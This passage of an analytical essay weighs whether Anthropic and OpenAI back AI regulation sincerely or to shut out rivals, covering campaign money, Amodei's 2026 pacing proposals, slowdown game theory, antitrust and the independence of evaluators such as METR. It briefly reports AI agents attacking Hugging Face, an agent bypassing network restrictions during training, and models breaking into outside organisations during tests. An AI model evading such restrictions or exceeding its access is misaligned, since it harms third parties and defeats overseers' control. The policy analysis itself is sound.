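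A single defeat does not show that the attacks worked. Both networks became more cautious afterwards. They spent $50.7 million during the primaries but only about $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election, and about 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races. One reason may be that their support had become a liability. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said that backing from an AI political committee would make them less likely to support a candidate.

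The New York primary is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading AI companies share a plan to regulate their rivals out of the market, because the people behind OpenAI and Anthropic paid for opposite sides of a campaign about an AI safety law. The primary is also an exception to a complaint by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action. Infobae reported him as saying that all the money was on the side of no regulation at all.

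Anthropic gave money as a company, whereas accounts of Leading the Future name investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as donors, but not OpenAI itself. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when the governor signed it, although Brockman's network campaigned against the act's author, Alex Bores. Brockman may have been following his own politics, or the network may have objected to the stricter bill that Bores first wrote. A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI could sound reasonable about regulation in public while its president paid to discourage legislators from proposing any. The campaign money is therefore some evidence that people at OpenAI wanted to delay rules, but very little evidence that they wanted rules as a barrier to competitors.

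Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret because, as with SB 53, a company afraid of AI and a company trying to raise its large rivals' costs would both want more legislators like Bores. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That is a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, but it would apply to any safety rule Anthropic already followed, including a good one.

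### What policy experts said

Lobbying filings leave out most of the ways companies influence policy, so in January and February 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, with people who had watched it happen. These experts were congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

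Experts in 15 of the interviews chose agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials think about. A company can do this by publishing its own safety policy, which legislators then treat as the starting point for a law. Experts chose advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and the funding of academic research in 10. They chose companies' control of information about their own models in 9, and the prestige of technology executives, whom politicians enjoy being around, in 7.

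Altman's testimony was closer to agenda-setting than to lobbying. He proposed licensing, and a threshold for requiring it, before senators had written a bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal included licensing in their framework four months later. However, Marcus also recommended prior approval at the hearing, and Graham already had nuclear licensing in mind, so the sequence does not prove that Altman persuaded anyone.

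Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought that AI developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to do it too, which is closer to Anthropic's position on SB 53. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at that point, though many worried about how much influence it had.

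These are informed opinions from a small, non-random sample. Showing people a list of methods may also have prompted them to mention some they would not have thought of. The numbers count how many interviews raised a method and don't measure how well it works. Fifteen experts could be right that companies try to set the agenda even if legislators mostly ignore the companies.

### What news reports contain

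*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news articles instead of interviews. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. They then looked for these in 100 articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had already compiled and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

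They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The largest groups involved influencing public debate and evading or reinterpreting existing laws. They also recorded the arguments people used to justify what the companies wanted. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

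How the researchers chose the articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Labelling the articles also took considerable judgement. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately, and their labels matched exactly for only 21 and had no overlap for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which does not show that another team would choose the same labels.

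Birhane and colleagues also define "capture" much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss's test does. They count an instance when a company plays down a risk or publicly complains that a rule is unfair, whether or not any official listens. They acknowledge that their results cannot show how such behaviour affects regulation, but still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

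The most useful finding for the licensing dispute is that all 11 kinds of argument favour less regulation or voluntary rules. This matches the worry among experts in Wei and colleagues' study that industry would get weak laws or none. But the Reuters articles date from October 2023 to March 2025, after the months when Altman and Microsoft called for licences. They are evidence of the industry's later campaign, and only indirect evidence of what OpenAI and Microsoft wanted in May 2023.

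Neither study measured whether policy changed. A researcher would have to compare a rule before and after a company's intervention and rule out other causes. The earlier drafts of SB 1047 are closer to such evidence than any lobbying total, because Anthropic asked for particular amendments in writing and legislators then adopted many of them. But other people may have wanted the same changes.

### Evidence in public comments

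Companies can also influence regulators by giving them information that nobody else has. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

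Businesses' comments contained less technical evidence than other commenters' did, which suggests that businesses were not overwhelming regulators with it. Universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to their associations.

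Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry captures regulators through information. This seems broadly right, but their business category includes every kind of company that commented, and OpenAI or Google might behave differently from the rest. A company can also have influence without citing anything. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other federal rules, which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more effect on the final text than others did. They could not test this for AI because many of the 40 proposals and requests had not led to regulation.

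## Whether the companies accepted costs to themselves

A company spends very little to testify in favour of licensing or to pay lobbyists to discuss it, and loses far more by delaying a profitable model. Such a delay is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a company seeking only protection from its rivals would not have delayed the model.

Suppose again that an observer starts out thinking the two motives are equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a company that fears its technology would delay a model 40% of the time, and one that wants only protection would do so 10% of the time. A delay then raises the probability that the company is acting from fear from 50% to 80%, or 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1). If both kinds of company would delay 40% of the time, the probability stays at 50%, however much the delay costs.

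In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that a burdensome act is informative when the burden is greater for people who would like to fake it. Delaying a model's release can work this way, because a company that fears the risks gets some safety in return for its lost sales. But a delay is weak evidence of that fear if the government ordered it, the model was going to be late anyway, or customers and investors reward the company for it.

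### What Amodei and Altman asked for in 2026

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was speeding up the development of better AI and safety research was not keeping pace. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which suggested to him that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

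He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access without waiting for anyone else.

His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts:

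- A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models and could block both release and internal training.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
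- Models above certain capability thresholds could not be trained or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor with no human involved. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

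Amodei also wanted to keep existing liability, the subject Erick Erickson had accused him in September of avoiding. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought that in most areas states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one.

Amodei's plan comes close to a licence, though he did not call it one. The tests Altman proposed in 2023 would have come before release, while Amodei's plan would also cover training and internal use. More importantly, Altman's threshold was above everything OpenAI sold at the time. Amodei's rules would have applied to models Anthropic was already building, so it is hard to explain them as an attempt to delay immediate regulation. They could still burden a rival more than they burdened Anthropic.

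Altman and Greg Brockman published an OpenAI essay the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman's main question for the first threshold was whether people could still monitor the model.

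They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

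In 2023 Altman wanted a government agency that could take a licence away. The new essay similarly requires proof of safety before going further, but gives governments no specific role. It does not explain who would check the proof or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, so Altman may have meant these standards as an addition to a law, but as written they would restrict OpenAI only as far as it agreed.

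### What the companies gave up

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). He said no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

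Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up almost half of its lead.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the wait that Amodei wanted in law. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The wait probably slows their work only slightly, because they can keep using the old model. If the new one would make them 20% faster, they lose 14 × 0.2, or 2.8 days of work at the old pace. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days. Parekh notes that Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

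Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. People with these skills are scarce, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have hired less valuable people instead.

OpenAI's costs began after the attack on Hugging Face, when it paused work on its Astra model and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Holland & Knight. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later said this pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Then, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety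 concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

The shelved model is perhaps the best evidence of sacrifice by OpenAI, since a finished product could have started earning money at once. But the gap it left was short, because by 1 December HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* linked to a report that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

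### Reasons to discount these costs

Companies did not always withhold models voluntarily. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, argues that an executive order of June 2026 created involuntary licensing in practice, even though the order described its testing programme as voluntary. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Neither restriction shows what the companies would have done on their own.

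OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the September pause to an agent that got past network restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. A company with no interest in public safety might also pause after such an accident, if only to find out what went wrong.

Anthropic denied that an incident caused its delay, but critics suspected that the model was simply late. One, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Amodei of missing a schedule and presenting this as "heroic moral restraint". Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft. So Amodei didn't invent the safety reason for his November essay, and a company that misleads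 investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits. But the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, which any profit-seeking company would want to protect.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The rise of $14.57 added about $3.6 billion to the value of the roughly 245 million shares listed for Amodei. The delay may not have caused the rise, especially since the prospectus had already mentioned it, but a sacrifice is weaker evidence against regulatory capture when shareholders end up richer.

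Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC. That fairly describes what Amodei had proposed, but it also means the companies' sales continued.

By 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. How much this cost Anthropic depends on what it had ready to sell. Its newest released models were three weeks old, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the training delay did not affect models already on sale. However, people familiar with internal debates said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much more capable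 unreleased models, in which case the pause may have been expensive.

Anthropic was also slowing down from a much higher speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, it would have made about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

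The strongest evidence against Anthropic is that it withdrew a promise, made in its safety policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a promise requires no sacrifice until a company has to keep it, and Anthropic removed it when it faced strong competitors and a pause would have set it back. Anthropic can answer that pausing alone would only have let a less careful company take the lead, which may be true but was also true when it made the promise.

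### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks thought the companies should slow down without asking for anything. In a post of 13 September, quoted at length by Townhall (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". They had a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, he argued, and they claimed that their lead was widening. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, they could stop. They did not need a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. (He also questioned the evaluators' independence.)

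Sacks then argued that slowing down would be in the companies' own interest, because they faced enormous liability if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack and customers already avoided unpredictable products. After the Hugging Face attack, he said, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. He added that demanding their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. The companies would earn goodwill by slowing down without that condition, but if they did not slow down, he would conclude that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick for the election season.

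The summer's accidents support his point about reliability. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. A bank choosing an AI agent would reasonably worry about such break-ins, so a company might delay a model to sell a better one. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports a similar argument from Mark Zuckerberg, that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy dangerous products.

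Customers mostly punish a company for failures that affect them. A buyer who wants a reliable coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Companies can be held liable for some of that harm, but no company could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter companies enough.

Anthropic met part of Sacks's challenge. It delayed a model without a law requiring it to, and it accepted in writing that new rules should not replace liability. It kept asking for legislation, which Sacks again called regulatory capture, but it had not made slowing down conditional on new rules.

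### Why a company might lose by slowing down alone

Amodei replied to Sacks that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, he argued that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

Game theory makes this answer more precise. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell in the table shows A's result, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

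| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

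A law could solve the problem by fining any company that races. Racing alone would then be worth 4 minus the fine, and racing together 2 minus the fine. Any fine larger than 1 would make slowing down the better choice whether or not the other company races. So a company can sincerely want to slow down, refuse to do it alone, and ask for a law that binds everyone. Sacks was wrong to treat the request for a law as proof of another motive.

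However, a cartel can produce the same numbers. The next table shows the calculation for two cases. In one, AI is dangerous, and racing increases the harm each company expects to suffer. In the other, AI is harmless, and racing only makes each company spend more on training.

| Outcome for a company | Dangerous AI: sales minus expected harm | Harmless AI: sales minus training costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
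| Both slow down | 5 − 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 5 − 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| It races alone | 6.5 − 2.5 | 7 − 3 | 4 |
| It slows down alone | 3.5 − 2.5 | 3 − 2 | 1 |

The companies want the same agreement to slow down whether AI is dangerous or harmless, because their payoffs are identical in both cases. Their wish to slow down together therefore cannot show which motive they have. A slowdown also benefits the public if AI is dangerous, but if AI is harmless, the public waits longer for better products so that two companies can save money. The American Conservative's account of an AI cartel describes the harmless case.

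How the companies use the money they save by not racing is better evidence of their motives. A cartel would keep it, while a company frightened of AI would spend much of it on safety. Anthropic's transfer of senior staff to alignment and security fits fear somewhat better, although some of that work also improves its products.

Anthropic's decision to move first is harder to interpret. A company facing the payoffs in the table would not slow down alone, whether it was frightened or collusive. Either Anthropic's leaders cared about harm to people outside the company, which the table leaves out, or slowing down hurt the company less than the table shows. The second possibility would support Sacks. The more Anthropic lost by delaying, the stronger the evidence that it was sincere, and the stronger the case for a law that makes rivals delay too.

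Sacks could also reply that companies compete repeatedly. Each could slow down as long as the other did, and return to racing permanently if the other cheated. A company that cheated would get 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d / (1 − d), which exceeds the gain of 1 when d is greater than one half. Two companies this patient could therefore keep to a slowdown without a law.

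This works only if each company can see what the others are doing. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, and they published OpenAI's perplexity figures partly to help with this. There must also always be a next round, because the threat to race later would be worthless if recursive self-improvement let one company pull permanently ahead.

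Competition from other companies weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and on one index the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot's position also weakens Amodei's case for an American law, since the law would not bind Moonshot. Amodei thought the United States had time to slow down because its companies led China by six to 12 months, and he wanted tighter export controls to preserve that lead. A 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead if it delayed everything, though it would probably delay much less.

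### The antitrust question

An agreement among AI companies to slow development may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, which can include agreeing to produce less. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

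AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their complaint relied on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They argued that a slowdown would make their AI subscriptions less valuable (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to slow*). They accepted that AI development needed to slow down for safety, but objected that an agreement among competitors let each company avoid accountability for its own conduct.

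Amodei could have used a published essay to start a cartel, as he is accused of doing, though this would be odd because cartels usually operate in secret. Companies can also coordinate by announcing their intentions, and a public essay is an easy way for one company to tell a rival that it would slow down if the rival did.

Antitrust lawyers disagreed about how a court would see an agreement to slow down. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told reporters that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output before they look at its purpose. The companies could have agreed on safety procedures instead, and any delay would have been a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that preventing a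 catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law would protect such agreements as ancillary restraints, which are limits on competition that a legitimate joint project needs.

Roger Alford, a law professor who also served in the antitrust division, pointed to the opposite danger, that companies might agree not to adopt safety measures. European carmakers once worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common safety standard can limit how much safety anyone offers, which is a good reason to let governments set it, or at least to let companies exceed it.

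A law would remove most of the legal risk, because obeying a statute is not conspiracy. American courts also generally allow rivals to lobby together for a law that restricts competition, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Legislation is therefore the safest route whether companies want a safety standard or a cartel. As with OpenAI's lobbying on information sharing, the scope of any exemption would be better evidence of motive than the request for one.

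### The objection that the proposals are too weak

Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. In September Representative Ro Khanna wanted criminal penalties as well as civil liability, and a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu welcomed outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models, now and in the future.

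The November essay did not satisfy critics either. Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting the superintelligence ban he had introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei rejected a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His critics can reply that waiting two or three months changes very little if nobody knows how to control the model by then.

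Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argued that regulators cannot judge models case by case because no one can reliably predict what a new model might do. They feared that companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval", and called this a possible form of regulatory capture. Sacks used the same term for rules he thought were too restrictive. thezvi supported most of Amodei's principles but worried that companies could easily game the risk reports, and wanted Anthropic to explain how the tests would have any force.

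Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, compared the essay with Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic had promoted only one federal bill, its own autumn draft, which would have overridden some state laws. The essay, published within weeks of that draft, left states free to pass stricter laws and called for a broader power to block models. Amodei had said in June that Anthropic and other safety advocates focused on modest measures such as transparency because little else had seemed possible. That reason explains the company's earlier caution better than it explains the autumn draft, which was written after Amodei had publicly asked for mandatory tests.

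Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation, and said he would love to be wrong. He suggested that someone write the bill Amodei's essay described and ask whether Anthropic supported it. Supporting that bill would be better evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay, because Anthropic could not end a law when it became inconvenient.

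## Who would define the danger, and what this suggests for a guardian AI

Amodei's November plan would have a government agency set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed them without matching safeguards. The agency would first need advice on which capabilities are dangerous, which tests detect them and which developers it can safely ignore. Most of the people who could give that advice work for AI companies or used to. The agency might therefore come to see the danger much as the companies do, even if every official and executive were honest.

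The legal scholar James Kwak described something similar in banking, which he called cultural capture, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Regulators adopt an industry's view of the public interest because they move in the same circles as the people they supervise and respect their expertise. Honest dependence of this kind would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent, but it could harm the public just as much.

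### How a company's practice becomes the standard

Two months after Altman's testimony, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a detailed design for regulating the most capable models. (This is the white paper that Jeremy Howard answered, although they thank him for his feedback.) They wanted a process for writing safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report what they were building, and a way to make developers comply. The options they considered for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisor with the power to fine, to licences. A licence could cover only the wide release of a model, or its training as well, because thieves can steal a model and staff can use it before release. Like Altman, they thought licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive.

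Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research lab. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities and think tanks, and authorship did not commit anyone or their employer to everything in the paper. Still, company staff helped to define "frontier AI" before any American regulator had to.

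"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It admitted uncertainty about where to draw the line. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Unfair hiring software was outside its scope, though it said the harms of existing systems also needed urgent attention. An agency built on this definition would employ people who study weapons and loss of control, and would probably keep finding that those were the important dangers.

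Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to pilot safety practices with academics and campaigners. Practices that worked would become formal standards, which could then become law. This is probably the best starting point, since only developers have frontier models to practise on. But a company naturally designs a test around its own models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test wrongly fails 5% of safe models built like the company's own and 20% of safe models built in some other way. Over three releases of safe models, the company has a 14% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.95³), while a rival with an unusual design has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). This can happen without anyone cheating, and the regulator may never notice, because a wrongly refused model looks the same in the records as a dangerous one.

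One definition in the paper's appendix has a similar effect. It would regulate only models expected to be more capable than those already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, which resembles Altman's phrase about models "previously shown to be safe". Anderljung and colleagues recognized that merely being different from a cleared model may be enough to make a new model risky, since it may use a better algorithm or better data. The regulator would have a good safety reason to treat a newcomer with a new method more strictly than a company whose last model passed, because the newcomer has no cleared model to serve as a reference point.

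They also warned about capture. They wrote that regulators without enough expertise would depend on the companies, and that even when regulators have the expertise, regulation can strengthen established companies, an effect its designers should actively resist. A licensing regime could centralise power in the companies that held licences, and governments could abuse the power to refuse licences. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, a wide range of interests in rule-making, independent experts, rotation of officials and waiting periods before officials can work for companies they regulated. Most of these measures deal with officials' loyalties, and only the independent experts deal with regulators' reliance on the companies for knowledge. By 2026 people were arguing about whether such experts existed.

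### The dispute over evaluators

The best-known candidate is METR, the non-profit whose staff Anthropic brought in after pledging to accept embedded evaluators. David Sacks questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The American Conservative reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* noted that METR's staff also include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

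Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the larger allegation that METR ultimately relies on the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose Anthropic shares help to fund the foundations that support it. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. It cited Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

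At the $965 billion valuation Protos used, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. A report that knocked 1% off Anthropic's value would then cost the foundation $77 million, slightly more than the $71 million METR said it had raised in six months. So the motive Bass describes could be real, at least for a donor who cares about the size of the foundation. But his argument holds only if a donor actually pressured METR, and METR has other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation.

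METR says that it runs on donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. According to its *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, described a looser rule in an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. She said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has presumably tightened the rule since. In the same post, she said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

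METR also uses access and tokens that the companies provide, which in effect let it use their models for free. This is not income, but METR could not do much of its work without it, and a company that disliked a report could provide less.

The American Conservative wrote that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies "each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity" over that period, which is not the same as Anthropic paying Accenture that amount. The magazine was right that Anthropic pays Accenture, since it funds Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, and the deal lets Accenture work for other developers too, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded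 evaluation*.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture may struggle to meet the second condition, because it earns money helping companies and governments deploy AI. Whatever one thinks of its donors, METR appears to meet all three.

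METR's published work is hard to reconcile with a claim by Hot Air, a conservative site, that all the outside auditors are legally but not "functionally" separate from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's report on how much Anthropic's development had sped up appeared two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

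The more serious problem is that Anthropic chooses its examiner and decides what the examiner sees, which would be true even if METR's staff had never met anyone from the company. METR's early work was weaker still. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without enough access and with no right to tell outsiders what it found. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that, under the terms of October 2026, six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems, but not to customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier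 of access still need its approval to publish.

Anthropic used this sort of power in November. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons may well be true, but because either would justify the same redactions, a reader cannot tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects Anthropic.

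An examiner with full access to a company may still have to take its word. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to sabotage anything important. The reviewers later said they had assumed many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

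More money would not quickly produce more independent experts. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Insiders may also be afraid to help. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two researchers believed OpenAI had dismissed them in the autumn because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

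### What a guardian AI would be

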